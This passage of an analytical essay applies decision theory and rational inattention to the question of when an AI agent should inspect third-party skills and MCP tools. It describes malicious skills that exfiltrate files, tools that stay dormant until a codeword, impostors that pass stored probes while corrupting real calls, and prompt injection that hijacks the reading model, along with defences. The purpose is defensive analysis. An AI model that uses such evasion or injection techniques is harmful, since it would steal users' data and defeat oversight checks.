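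A registry that samples at random may also discourage attackers from publishing, but that is a separate benefit from what the sample reveals.

### Reading some of the files

An agent can sample within a single tool too, by reading some of its files instead of all of them. If one of m files is malicious and the agent reads k of them at random, it finds the bad one with probability k/m. Reading 3 files out of 10 gives a 30% chance. If b files are malicious, the chance of finding at least one comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

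P(at least one) = 1 − C(m − b, k) / C(m, k)

If two of 10 files are bad, reading three at random finds at least one bad file with probability 1 − C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 1 − 56/120, or 53%, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from m.

An agent may need to read more than one file to recognize an attack. Guo and colleagues describe attacks split between the instructions and a script, in which the instructions have the agent prepare a file that the script then uses to do harm. Neither part needs to look fully malicious on its own. If the agent must read two particular files out of 10 to recognize the attack, reading three at random will include both only 6.7% of the time.

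The same arithmetic applies to sampling lines within a file. Liu and colleagues found a copy of a legitimate presentation skill whose instructions had grown from 484 lines to 487. The three new lines told the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to an attacker. Someone who read a random tenth of the 487 lines would have a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three, and even then might not find it suspicious. Comparing the file with the original would reveal all three.

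An agent that knows where attacks tend to be can do better than reading files at random. In the 157 malicious skills, 84% of the vulnerabilities were in SKILL.md, the instruction file, and only 8.5% were in executable code. VirusTotal found that 62% of the malicious skills it examined contained no malicious code. An agent that can read only one file should read SKILL.md, though it would still miss the calculator's reverse shell.

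If an agent chooses files at random instead of in a fixed order, an attacker can't know which ones it will skip. An agent that reads k of the m files in a package has a k/m chance of finding a single bad file, wherever it is. But the attacker can lower that chance by adding harmless files. If the agent reads three files, adding 90 harmless ones to a package of 10 cuts the chance from 30% to 3%.

### Making test calls

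When the agent can't open the files, as with a remote MCP server, it can call the tool with test inputs and look at the replies. If a tool misbehaves on a share e of inputs, and the test inputs are independent random draws, then n calls reveal the misbehavior with probability

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Test calls | e = 10% | e = 1% | e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 6% |
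| 512 | Almost 100% | 99.4% | 40% |

The rule of three also applies here. After 512 clean calls, e is probably below 0.6%, or one call in 170. This is reassuring for an accidental bug, which should also be rare in use if the agent's real calls resemble the test calls.

An attacker can make a tool behave differently in testing than in use by choosing what triggers the harmful behavior. A converter might work correctly until it receives a file that contains a real bank account number. If no test file contains one, e is zero in testing, however many calls the agent makes, but it could be 100% for the files the agent cares about. The formula is still correct for the test inputs, but the agent can't use it to draw conclusions about the real ones.

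Attackers can also make triggers too rare to hit by chance. Liu and colleagues found two skills that stayed dormant until they received a particular codeword. If a codeword is eight random lowercase letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and 512 random guesses have about a 1 in 400 million chance of including the right one. Random testing therefore protects against attackers only when the agent can generate the inputs that trigger the attack and the tool can't distinguish a test from real use.

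### Comparing a tool with its past behavior

Test calls are more useful when the agent knows what the replies should be. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to check whether an MCP tool is still the one that someone approved. At approval, the system sends the tool a range of valid inputs, called probes, and stores the replies. Before the agent uses the tool later, the system secretly picks some of the probes at random, resends them and compares the new replies with the stored ones, ignoring details that normally change, such as timestamps. If the replies differ too much, or if two candidate tools match about equally well, the system does not choose a tool.

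The number of probes needed depends mainly on how differently an impostor behaves. Chen and colleagues measure the difference between two replies on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the smallest gap between an impostor's average distance from the stored replies and the genuine tool's. With N candidates that include the genuine tool, the closest match is correct with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of probes m satisfies

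m > (2/γ²) ln(2N/δ)

With 10 candidates, δ = 5% and γ = 0.5, 48 probes per candidate are enough. If γ is 0.1, the formula requires about 1,200 per candidate. Adding impostors has a much smaller effect on this number because N is inside the logarithm. With 20 candidates and γ = 0.5, it rises only from 48 to 54.

In one test, the system had to pick out each genuine tool from among eight impostors that had copied its description. It chose correctly 95.6% of the time with at most 12 probes, while methods that relied on descriptions did little better than the one-in-nine rate of random guessing. A simple check for identical replies did as well as the more elaborate distance measure. The test excluded tools whose impostors all gave the same replies as the original, so the results don't apply to those tools.

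Chen and colleagues also replaced tools that an agent was using with altered versions. For eight of these, at least some stored probes could reveal the change. Checking for identical replies rejected all eight with 64 or more probes, while the distance measure needed 512. Two other altered tools passed every time because they gave the original reply to every stored probe and corrupted only calls the agent made in its work. Sending more of the same probes could not have exposed them.

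With the check, nine of the agent's 16 tasks still received corrupted data from an altered tool, compared with 15 without it. The agent's measured success at the tasks was the same in both cases, so someone who watched only whether it finished its work would not have noticed the corruption.

The method has limits that more probes cannot remove. It cannot detect a tool that returns the right answers while sending the user's data elsewhere. It also misses a tool that was already malicious when someone approved it, because the tool's replies will match the stored ones. Finally, it needs a trusted record for comparison, which an agent doesn't have the first time it encounters a tool from an unknown developer.

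Tools that are not malicious also change. Chen and colleagues tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers repeatedly over eleven weeks, and seven gave different replies at some point even though their version numbers had been fixed. A changed reply is a reason to inspect the tool again, but at that rate an agent that dropped every tool whose replies changed could lose about one in eight within three months.

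## When reading the full contents is worth the cost

Inspecting a tool is worthwhile when it raises the agent's expected payoff by more than it costs. Decision theorists call this increase the value of information: the expected payoff from choosing after learning something, minus the expected payoff from the best choice without that knowledge. The payoffs from the file-converter example are enough to calculate it. All the dollar values below are illustrative.

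### A perfect inspection

Without an inspection, the agent expects (1 − p)B − pL from using a tool and nothing from declining it. Using it is better when

p < B / (B + L)

For the converter, with B = $10 and L = $1,000, this threshold is 0.99%. Using it unread at p = 1% lost 10 cents on average because 1% is just above the threshold.

A perfect inspection flags every malicious tool and no benign ones. If the agent would otherwise have used the tool, the inspection saves it pL on average. If it would otherwise have declined, the inspection earns it (1 − p)B. Left to itself, the agent would have made the better of those two choices, so the value of inspecting is the smaller of the two amounts:

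value of a perfect inspection = min(pL, (1 − p)B)

The inspection pays if c is below this value, which is the case when

c/L < p < 1 − c/B

If inspecting the converter costs 5 cents, it pays for any p between 0.005% and 99.5%.

The interval has two ends because information that cannot change a choice is worth nothing. An agent certain that a tool is benign will use it whatever the files contain, and one certain that it is malicious will decline it. When the agent is nearly certain either way, an inspection could change the choice, but too rarely to cover its cost. The value of inspecting is highest at p = B/(B + L), where the agent has no preference between using the tool and declining it. There it equals BL/(B + L), or $9.90 for the converter. This maximum is always less than B because the agent can decline for free, so a $10 task never justifies an $11 inspection, however large the possible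 loss.

Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities of disease, a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold. Below the first, the doctor neither tests nor treats, and above the second, the doctor treats without testing. For an agent, declining a tool takes the place of treatment. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) traces part of the calculation to Charles Peirce, who used it in 1884 to value tornado forecasts. Peirce considered only places where tornadoes were rare, so his formula covers only the lower half of the interval between the two thresholds.

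Language-model agents can apply a rule like this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks its user a question only if the expected improvement in the task outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A language model simulated the users, so the size of the gain with real people is uncertain. Other systems choose whichever question most reduces their uncertainty, even if the answer doesn't matter for the task. An agent could make the same mistake by reading a long reference file about a tool that doesn't help it decide whether to use the tool.

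### Inspections that make mistakes

Real inspections miss some malicious tools and flag some benign ones. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the net gain for an agent that would otherwise use the tool, and that declines whatever the inspection flags, is

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The first term is the loss that the agent avoids, and the second is the benefit that it gives up because of false alarms. For an agent that would otherwise decline, the net gain is simply the expected value of inspecting first:

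(1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L − c

Setting each expression to zero gives the two ends of the new interval:

(fB + c) / (dL + fB) < p < ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − d)L)

The table compares a perfect inspection with a scanner that has d = 76.9% and f = 1.13%, the rates Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured in *SkillGate* when attackers did not know the scanner existed. B is $10 and c is 5 cents.

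| Loss L | Without inspection, use if p is below | Perfect inspection pays for p between | Scanner pays for p between |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9.1% | 0.05% and 99.5% | 0.21% and 29.8% |
| $1,000 | 0.99% | 0.005% and 99.5% | 0.02% and 4.1% |
| $5,000 | 0.20% | 0.001% and 99.5% | 0.004% and 0.84% |

Errors reduce the upper end of the range far more than they raise the lower end. The scanner misses 23% of malicious tools, so a pass is not very reassuring when the loss is large. Suppose L is $5,000 and p is 2%. A pass lowers p to 0.47%, but using the tool is worthwhile only below 0.20%. The agent would decline the tool whether the scanner flagged or passed it, so it should decline without scanning and save the 5 cents.

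### How false alarms cancel the benefit

Now suppose p is 0.16%, the rate from the audit by Liu and colleagues (0.1596% before rounding). If L is $5,000, using the converter without reading it is worth about $2.00. Scanning it first avoids $6.14 of expected loss but gives up 11 cents of expected benefit, a net gain of about $6.02 before subtracting c.

With L at $100, the same scanner avoids 12.3 cents of expected loss and still gives up 11.3 cents of benefit. The net gain is about one cent, so the scan isn't worth running if it costs more than that. The scanner is equally accurate in both cases, but its false alarms cost the same however much damage an attack would do.

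When L is below about $92, the formula gives a negative number even if the scan is free, but only because it assumes that the agent declines every flagged tool. A flag from this scanner raises p from 0.16% to 9.8%. If L is $50, using the converter is worthwhile as long as p is below 16.7%, so the agent should use it despite the flag. The scan then has no effect on the choice, so its value is zero rather than negative. An agent should therefore compare the new p with B/(B + L) before it acts on a flag.

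Which scanner is best also depends on L. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the full version of Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones. VirusTotal caught only 21.6% and flagged four. At p = 0.16% and B = $10, and with an agent that ignores any verdict too weak to change its choice, the two are worth:

| Loss L | VirusTotal | Sentry (full) |
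|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.02 | $0 |
| $1,000 | $0.33 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $1.71 | $5.51 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $7.39 |

The more sensitive scanner is worthless when the possible loss is small, because most of its flags are false. For very large losses the more cautious scanner is worthless, because a pass from it is only weak evidence that a skill is safe. The two are worth the same at a loss of about $1,900. But VirusTotal did much better on the skills that came from real attackers, catching 87.9% of them. At that rate it would be worth $7.00 when L is $5,000, more than Sentry's scanner would be worth even if it caught every attack.

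The same trade-off arises when setting the sensitivity of a single scanner. The model that Huang and colleagues trained can catch 99% of malicious skills from unfamiliar attack families instead of 95.6%, but its false-alarm rate then rises from 3.3% to 22.6%. The extra sensitivity is worth having only if L is above roughly $35,500 at p = 0.16%, or about $5,600 at p = 1%.

Most inspections will look wasted afterwards. With L at $5,000, the scanner of Yang and colleagues correctly stops about one tool in 815, and it passes almost 99% of tools, which the agent would have used anyway. The $6.02 is an average over rare savings of $5,000. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, distinguish the value information has before someone sees it from the value it has afterwards. A buyer has to decide using the value beforehand, a difficulty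 that economists call the buyer's inspection paradox. An agent that stopped inspecting because its last 500 inspections had changed nothing would be using the value afterwards.

### Repeated use, extreme losses and sandboxes

If an agent uses a tool many times, the value of an inspection depends on how the damage occurs. A malicious converter might secretly upload each file it converts. Every use then brings a new benefit and a new risk, but one inspection covers them all, provided that the tool does not change:

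net gain over n uses = n[p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B] − c

With L at $100 per file, a 5-cent scan is not worth it for one conversion but pays for itself after about five.

A converter that steals a password on its first run is different, because the loss occurs once while the benefits of a harmless converter continue. Each false alarm now costs the agent nB. With L at $5,000 and 100 planned uses, a benign converter is worth $1,000, and the agent should use it at any p below 16.7%. A flag that raises p to 9.8% is no longer enough reason to decline, but it could still justify a better inspection, because a wrong decision in either direction now loses much more.

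When losses vary, L should be the average loss, which a few disasters can dominate. Suppose 99 out of 100 malicious converters cost their victims $100 each and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,100, so using the converter without reading it is worthwhile only if p is below 0.1%. An agent that used the typical loss of $100 would accept a p of up to 9.1%. Experience might not correct this mistake, because 100 incidents have a 37% chance of including none of the expensive ones.

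Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss larger than x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss. If α is greater than 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). If m is $100, the average is $200 when α = 2 and $1,100 when α = 1.1. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the tool is not worth using unless inspection catches every attack. Real losses cannot exceed what the agent can reach or owe, so the average depends heavily on that limit.

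When some losses are extreme, d can't simply be the share of attacks that an inspection catches, because p·d·L is correct only if the inspection is equally likely to catch attacks that cause small and large losses. In the example with the $1 million loss, a scanner that caught the 99 converters with small losses and missed the one with the large loss would detect 99% of the attacks but prevent only about 1% of the expected loss. Detection does vary by type of attack. Among the real attackers' skills that Guo and colleagues collected, VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those that delivered malware but only 9.1% of the 33 that stole credentials.

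Instead of inspecting a tool, an agent can run it in a sandbox that limits what the tool can reach. Suppose a sandbox reduces L from $5,000 to $100. At p = 0.16%, this saves $7.82 per tool before the cost of the sandbox, compared with $6.02 from scanning. Scanning the sandboxed tool as well adds only about a cent to the savings, so an agent with a good sandbox has much less reason to read the tool's contents.

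A converter suits a sandbox because it needs only an input file and somewhere to write the result, not network access. A tool that sends email can't work without access to email. If isolation breaks a share b of benign tools, it costs the agent (1 − p)bB, just as false alarms do. Breaking one tool in ten would cost $1.00 per converter. A sandbox also doesn't prevent harm in the output itself, such as a wrong figure in a converted spreadsheet.

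Being able to undo the damage also lowers L. When users could easily correct the assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built, asking a question first often had no advantage over acting and being corrected. Similarly, an agent that runs the converter on copies of its files can recover from file corruption, though it cannot undo the theft of a password.

### Why free information should never hurt

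If an agent can ignore a flag, a free inspection never has negative value in this model. This is an instance of a general theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies earlier versions of the theorem by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

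The proof is short in the case of a tool. Let x be the part of the expected payoff from using the tool that comes from cases where the inspection would flag it, and let y be the part from cases where it would pass:

x = (1 − p)fB − pdL

y = (1 − p)(1 − f)B − p(1 − d)L

Without the result, the agent must make one choice for both cases, so it can expect at most max(0, x + y). With the result, it can choose separately in each case and expects max(0, x) + max(0, y), which is never smaller. It is larger only if x and y have opposite signs, meaning that the agent would use the tool after one result and decline it after the other.

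The general proof has the same form. For each action j and each result k, let g(j, k) be the sum, over all possible states of the world, of the probability of that state and that result together, times the payoff of the action in that state. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

The left side is the expected payoff from seeing the result before choosing an action, and the right side is the payoff from choosing one action in advance. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that sees the result can still take the action it would have chosen in advance.

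*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives the same result geometrically, from the fact that an agent's best achievable payoff is a convex function of its beliefs. For a tool, the graph of that payoff slopes down from B as p rises, reaches zero at B/(B + L) and stays there. An inspection moves the agent's belief to a higher or lower p, and the average of the possible new values equals the original p. Because the graph is convex, this cannot lower the average payoff. David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments in the early 1950s gives a more general result. If adding random noise to one test reproduces the results of another, every agent that maximizes expected utility does at least as well with the first.

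The theorem covers only free information, but reading takes computation and time. A model may need thousands of tokens of reasoning to work out what a script does, even when the script is already in its context window. *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011) extends the value-of-information calculation to this kind of computation. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that someone with an endless supply of free information who always took more before deciding would never act.

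### When reading changes the reader

Skyrms sets out other premises of Good's theorem. One is that the test must not alter what the agent wants to know about. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello violates this premise by lighting a match to check that it is dry. Another is that the agent must expect to draw the right conclusion from the evidence and then act on it. Someone who expects a "mindworm" to reverse their judgment has good reason to refuse the evidence. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail in games, where acting on information may change the probabilities the agent faces. This applies to publishers who adapt to being inspected.

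Reading a tool's files can make the second premise false. A language model receives the text it is checking in the same form as its instructions, so text in a malicious file might lead it to conclude that the tool is safe or take control of what it does next. This attack is called prompt injection. Skyrms's closest example is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to make him believe that the rocks are harmless. Normally, someone who knows that they will soon assign a probability of 10% to something should assign it 10% now. Ulysses should not, because he knows that the song will cause his later belief, rather than any evidence about the rocks. For the same reason, an agent should calculate the new p from how often inspections of that kind have been wrong, rather than from its own confidence after reading the file.

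Let r be the probability that reading a malicious tool gives its publisher control of the reader, and let H be the resulting loss. For an agent that would otherwise use the tool, the net gain from inspecting becomes

p(1 − r)·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c − p·r·(H − L)

If a hijacked reader loses only what using the tool would have lost, H equals L and the last term disappears. The risk of reading then has the same effect as lowering the detection rate from d to (1 − r)d. This is usually a minor change for an agent that was about to use the tool, because using a skill would have exposed the model to its instructions anyway.

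Developers' tests give a rough idea of r. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against three GPT-5.6 models 2.94% to 3.77% of the time on average, while direct attacks in chat succeeded against one of them about 0.05% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of such attacks.

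When r is 3.77% and H equals L, the gain from scanning the $5,000 converter falls from $6.02 to $5.79. The risk matters much more in two other situations.

In the first case, the agent would otherwise decline, so reading exposes it to a danger it would have avoided. Suppose a converter looks suspicious enough for p to be 30%, L is $1,000, and the agent has a much better inspection, with d at 99% and f still at 1.13%. A free inspection would be worth $3.92 if reading carried no risk. With that risk included, the inspection loses $7.28 on average, so the agent should decline without opening the files.

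In the second case, the agent has more access while reading the files than the tool would have had while running. For example, an agent might plan to run the converter in a sandbox, where it could lose at most $100, but first read the files with full access to a user's accounts, where a hijacking could cost $5,000. At p = 0.16%, even a free scan then loses 29 cents per tool on average.

These figures could be too high, because many malicious tools don't try to control the reader. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), another version of the audit by Liu and colleagues, classes 16 of the 157 malicious skills as "Agent Hijackers", which override the agent's instructions but do not download and run code. Eight more do both. If only those 24 skills threatened a reader, and each succeeded 3.77% of the time, r would be about 0.6%. The figures could also be too low, because an attacker who knows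 which model reads the files can keep rewriting them until an attack works. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these attacks, says that 6,000 failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated one. He advises against running any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

Böttcher and Felder include a similar term for medical tests. They subtract the harm a test does to patients as well as its price, and show that a more harmful test is worth using over a narrower range of probabilities. A biopsy carries some risk for every patient, but in this model reading a file is dangerous only if the tool is malicious. The expected harm therefore grows with p and lowers the upper end of the interval more than it raises the lower end.

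### A reader without permissions

An agent can have a separate model read a third-party tool's full contents, so that the agent isn't directly exposed to any malicious instructions in them. If that model cannot take actions, it can do no damage itself even if the instructions influence it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a common design called the dual-LLM pattern. A planner can call tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text, has no tools, and only answers the planner's questions. Hidden instructions therefore cannot make the planner call a tool, but they can still corrupt an answer that the planner relies on. In one of the paper's examples, the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email. An injected instruction makes that model quote private notes in the draft, which the planner then sends.

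When the reader inspects a tool, its answer can be much shorter than an email. If it may return only "pass" or "flag", a malicious file can at most get itself passed. The agent then uses the tool and loses L, as it would after any other missed attack. H therefore equals L, and the extra term in the formula disappears. In the sandbox example, a free scan would gain about half a cent instead of losing 29 cents.

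A longer answer is more useful to both the agent and the attacker. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of agents, the quarantined model summarizes the text for the model that has access to the tools. It is instructed to ignore any commands in the text, describe them in neutral language, and leave out long quotations and untrusted web addresses. The summary can explain why a script looks dangerous, but it is safe only if the quarantined model follows those instructions while reading text designed to make it disobey them.

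Remote tools need repeated checks because a tool that looked harmless at first can produce malicious text later. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), a quarantined agent examines a tool's description and input schema at registration, and examines what the tool returns before the agent that holds the permissions sees it. The amount of inspection then grows with the number of calls.

A separate reader protects an agent better while it decides whether to use a skill than when it uses one. To use the skill, the agent still has to load SKILL.md, because it needs the instructions themselves and not a summary. If the reader missed an attack in the file, the agent with the permissions will now read it. The file is also read twice, once for inspection and once for use, whereas an agent that inspects the file itself has already loaded the instructions it needs.

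Ulysses's other precaution corresponds to taking permissions away from the agent while it reads. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyzes a monitor that revokes some of an agent's tools when it reads untrusted content and returns them after a trusted input or in a new session. The monitor can also check requests against a fixed rule, such as a list of people whom the agent may pay. These restrictions limit H during an inspection and L during use, but only if the agent cannot remove them itself. For one configuration, the paper's proof requires that the agent can neither change the settings nor run a command without the user's approval.

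## How closely to read when attention has a price

The model so far treats an inspection as a single purchase at price c, but an agent can choose how closely to read. Rational inattention is an economic theory of how much to learn before deciding.

*Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) began this line of work by assuming that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information. Later work mostly replaces the hard limit with a price. The decision-maker may choose any signal about the world, however precise or vague, but λ is subtracted from the payoff for each unit of information in it. An agent with a fixed token budget isn't given a λ, but tokens it uses on one tool are unavailable for the next, so λ stands for the value those tokens would have had there.

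### Pricing information by the uncertainty it removes

The unit of information comes from information theory. If a tool is malicious with probability p, the entropy of the agent's belief is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when p is 50%, where it equals 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At p = 0.16%, the rate from the audit by Liu and colleagues, entropy is only 0.012 nats because the agent is already almost sure that the tool is benign.

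Mutual information is the entropy before an inspection minus the average entropy after it. Suppose p is 50%, and an inspection catches 90% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. A flag raises p to 90% and a pass lowers it to 10%. Either result reduces the entropy from 0.693 nats to 0.325, a reduction of 0.368. At an illustrative λ of $20 per nat, the inspection costs $7.36.

### How an agent should make mistakes

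Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out what a decision-maker facing this price should do when choosing among a fixed list of options. The best strategy leaves some chance of error. The probability of each option follows a logit formula, which weights the option by the exponential of its payoff divided by λ, and also by how often the decision-maker chooses it overall. For an agent that uses a share s of all the tools it considers, the formula gives

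P(use | benign) = s·e^(B/λ) / (s·e^(B/λ) + 1 − s)

P(use | malicious) = s·e^(−L/λ) / (s·e^(−L/λ) + 1 − s)

The payoffs move the agent toward the right choice for the particular tool, while s moves it toward what it usually does. If λ is close to zero, the payoffs dominate and the agent is almost always right. If λ is very large, the agent acts on its prior belief alone. The agent can't set s separately, because s must equal the average of the two probabilities, weighted by 1 − p and p.

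Matějka and McKay also prove that using attention to distinguish two findings that lead to the same action is a waste. An agent that can only use or decline a tool should therefore seek a yes-or-no verdict rather than a detailed report.

Which mistakes remain depends on how much harm they would do. *Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives the example of an employer who pays for information about job applicants. The employer rarely turns away an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, and makes most of its mistakes on borderline applicants, where mistakes matter least.

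### When to read nothing

The logit formula can't settle whether to read at all. An agent that uses every tool unread has s = 1, which satisfies the formula at any λ, however foolish the policy. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the missing test, a condition on the options that a decision-maker never chooses. Applied to tools, it makes using everything unread optimal exactly when

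(1 − p)e^(−B/λ) + p·e^(L/λ) ≤ 1

The left side weighs up what the agent would get from starting to decline some tools. Declining a benign one forfeits B, so it gets a weight below 1. Declining a malicious one avoids L, so its weight is above 1. If the average weight is no more than 1, even the slightest attention costs more than it brings in. Solving for p gives a threshold:

p ≤ (1 − e^(−B/λ)) / (e^(L/λ) − e^(−B/λ))

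The same condition with the signs of B and L reversed shows when to decline unread.

For a converter with B = $10, L = $100 and p = 0.16%, the left side of the condition is 0.84 at λ = $20, so the agent reads nothing. At λ = $10 it is 35.6, so the agent reads. The agent's decision changes at a λ of just under $18.

| | λ = $20 per nat | λ = $10 per nat |
|---|---|---|
| Use unread if p is below | 0.27% | 0.0029% |
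| Decline unread if p is above | 39.5% | 63.2% |
| Malicious tools caught, at p = 0.16% | None | 98.2% |
| Benign tools declined, at p = 0.16% | None | 0.09% |
| Cost of attention per tool | $0 | 9.9 cents |
| Net gain per tool | $0 | 4.9 cents |

At λ = $10, the agent could pay 11.9 cents to become certain and avoid 16 cents of expected loss, for a net gain of 4.1 cents. It gains slightly more by accepting a little uncertainty.

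After this reading, a tool that the agent uses has a 0.0029% chance of being malicious, and one that it declines has a 63.2% chance. These match the two thresholds in the table because the agent reads only until its belief reaches a level at which more reading isn't worthwhile. The thresholds don't depend on p, so if p rose to 1%, the agent would read more closely, catch 99.7% of malicious tools and decline 0.59% of benign ones, and the tools it used would be just as safe as before. A scanner with fixed error rates doesn't adjust in this way, so a tool that passes it is more likely to be malicious in a more dangerous registry.

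### Files are priced by length

An agent pays for the tokens it reads, and a file has the same number of tokens whatever the agent believed beforehand. The entropy cost, however, depends on that belief. An inspection that catches 90% of malicious tools and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones costs $7.36 when p is 50%. When p is 0.16%, the agent reads the same file with the same care, but the inspection costs 5.6 cents because it removes only 0.0028 nats of uncertainty.

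The usual defense of the entropy cost is that it measures the number of questions someone has to ask. If they learn by asking yes-or-no questions of their own choosing, and each takes the same amount of attention, then the attention a well-designed series takes is proportional to the entropy it removes. At p = 0.16%, that is about one fifty-eighth of a question per tool. Nobody can ask a fraction of a question about one tool, but an agent could in principle ask whether a batch of 433 tools contains anything malicious, which is close to an even bet, and then split any batch that does. These questions take little attention only if someone already knows the answers, because a reader starting from nothing would have to inspect all 433 tools to answer the first one.

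Readers also can't choose any signal they like. Maćkowiak and colleagues repeat an example from Sims about a prospector who wants to know whether there is oil underground. The only way to find out is to drill a test well, which costs the same whatever the prospector expects. Opening a file is more like drilling than like asking an expert. An agent can decide which files to open and what to look for, but it can't simply choose to catch 98.2% of attacks with 0.09% false alarms.

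A simpler model may suit files better. In it, the agent either ignores a source or pays a flat price and learns everything in it. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, cite Grossman and Stiglitz's work from 1980 as an example of this approach. The perfect inspection of the last section is the same model, with its lower threshold at c/L. If c is 27 cents, that threshold nearly matches the entropy model's for the $100 loss at λ = $20, but they separate quickly as the loss grows:

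| Loss L | Flat price of 27 cents: read if p is above | Entropy cost, λ = $20: read if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 380 |
| $200 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 56,000 |
| $500 | 1 in 1,850 | 1 in 183 billion |

Doubling the loss L halves the flat-price threshold, but the entropy threshold depends on L exponentially. An agent that is nearly certain has almost no entropy left to remove, so warnings about very rare disasters cost almost nothing in the entropy model. When p is high, however, the entropy agent inspects less than the flat-price agent. With L at $100, the flat-price agent still opens a tool when p is 97%, while the entropy agent rejects any tool with p above 39.5% without reading it.

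The flat price also has faults. Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 1*, considers a similar assumption, that people either fully understand an option or learn nothing about it. He finds it reasonable for choices among many simple options but not among a few complex ones. A registry offers many options, some of them complex. Reading a 50-line SKILL.md is close to all-or-nothing, but an agent can stop at several points in a package with a dozen scripts.

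The flat price is the better guide for deciding whether to open a particular file, because token costs behave that way. The entropy model is still useful for its qualitative predictions, which are that attention should rise with the stakes and that the right amount is often zero. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect predictions like these to hold under other cost functions. They also conjecture that the theory fits best when someone repeatedly makes the same kind of decision with plenty of information available, which is a fair description of an agent screening skills.

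### Evidence from people and language models

Dean and Neligh tested the theory on students at New York University and Columbia. Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the payment for each answer depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so students could have been right every time by counting the balls, but very few of them counted.

The students adjusted their attention to the stakes. In one experiment they chose between a certain 50 points and a gamble that paid slightly more or slightly less depending on the balls. When the experimenters added a third option paying 100 points or nothing, people became more likely to choose the original gamble. In theories where attention is fixed, a new option can't make an existing one more popular. Rational inattention allows this, because the large prize gives people a reason to look at the balls, and some then discover that the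 original gamble is the best choice.

In another experiment, the reward for a correct answer ranged from 5 to 95 points. For 81% of the students, the answers were consistent with some cost of information, but accuracy generally rose more slowly than the entropy cost predicts. Under the entropy cost, accuracy at one reward determines λ, which then determines accuracy at every other reward. For example, someone who is right 60% of the time for 40 points should be right 72% of the time for 95 points. Csaba (2021), in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs*, describes this restriction as an elasticity of attention that always equals one.

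The students distinguished 60 red balls from 50 more reliably than 51 from 50, although the entropy cost also implies that people should find any two situations equally easy to tell apart if the payoffs are the same. It is hard to believe that any reader would catch three altered lines in a file of 487 as often as a reverse shell in plain view, but the entropy cost predicts this for an agent inspecting tools, provided that both would do the same damage. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a related experiment from 1977 in which people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, which should make no difference under the entropy cost.

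Some results are more favorable to the theory. When Dean and Neligh changed the prior probabilities, they found little sign that people neglected them, and mixed support for the prediction that beliefs after learning stay the same. They also report that Ambuehl and colleagues tested two other implications of the entropy cost in a market setting and found support for both. Maćkowiak and colleagues object that the entropy cost was never meant for someone who has to count balls one by one, which weakens the ball experiments as a general test. But their objection doesn't justify applying the entropy cost to tool inspection, because reading code line by line is much closer to counting balls than to questioning an expert.

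There is less evidence about language models. Zhao and Abdi (2026), in *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory*, had four models label 400 short texts as hate speech or not, at each of eleven levels of added typing errors. They then fitted a version of the Matějka–McKay formula to the results, and it matched the models' accuracy closely. The models' λ values ranged from 0.56 for GPT-3.5 to 0.85 for Gemini-2.0, on a scale where a correct label is worth 1. GPT-5.2 had a λ of 0.63.

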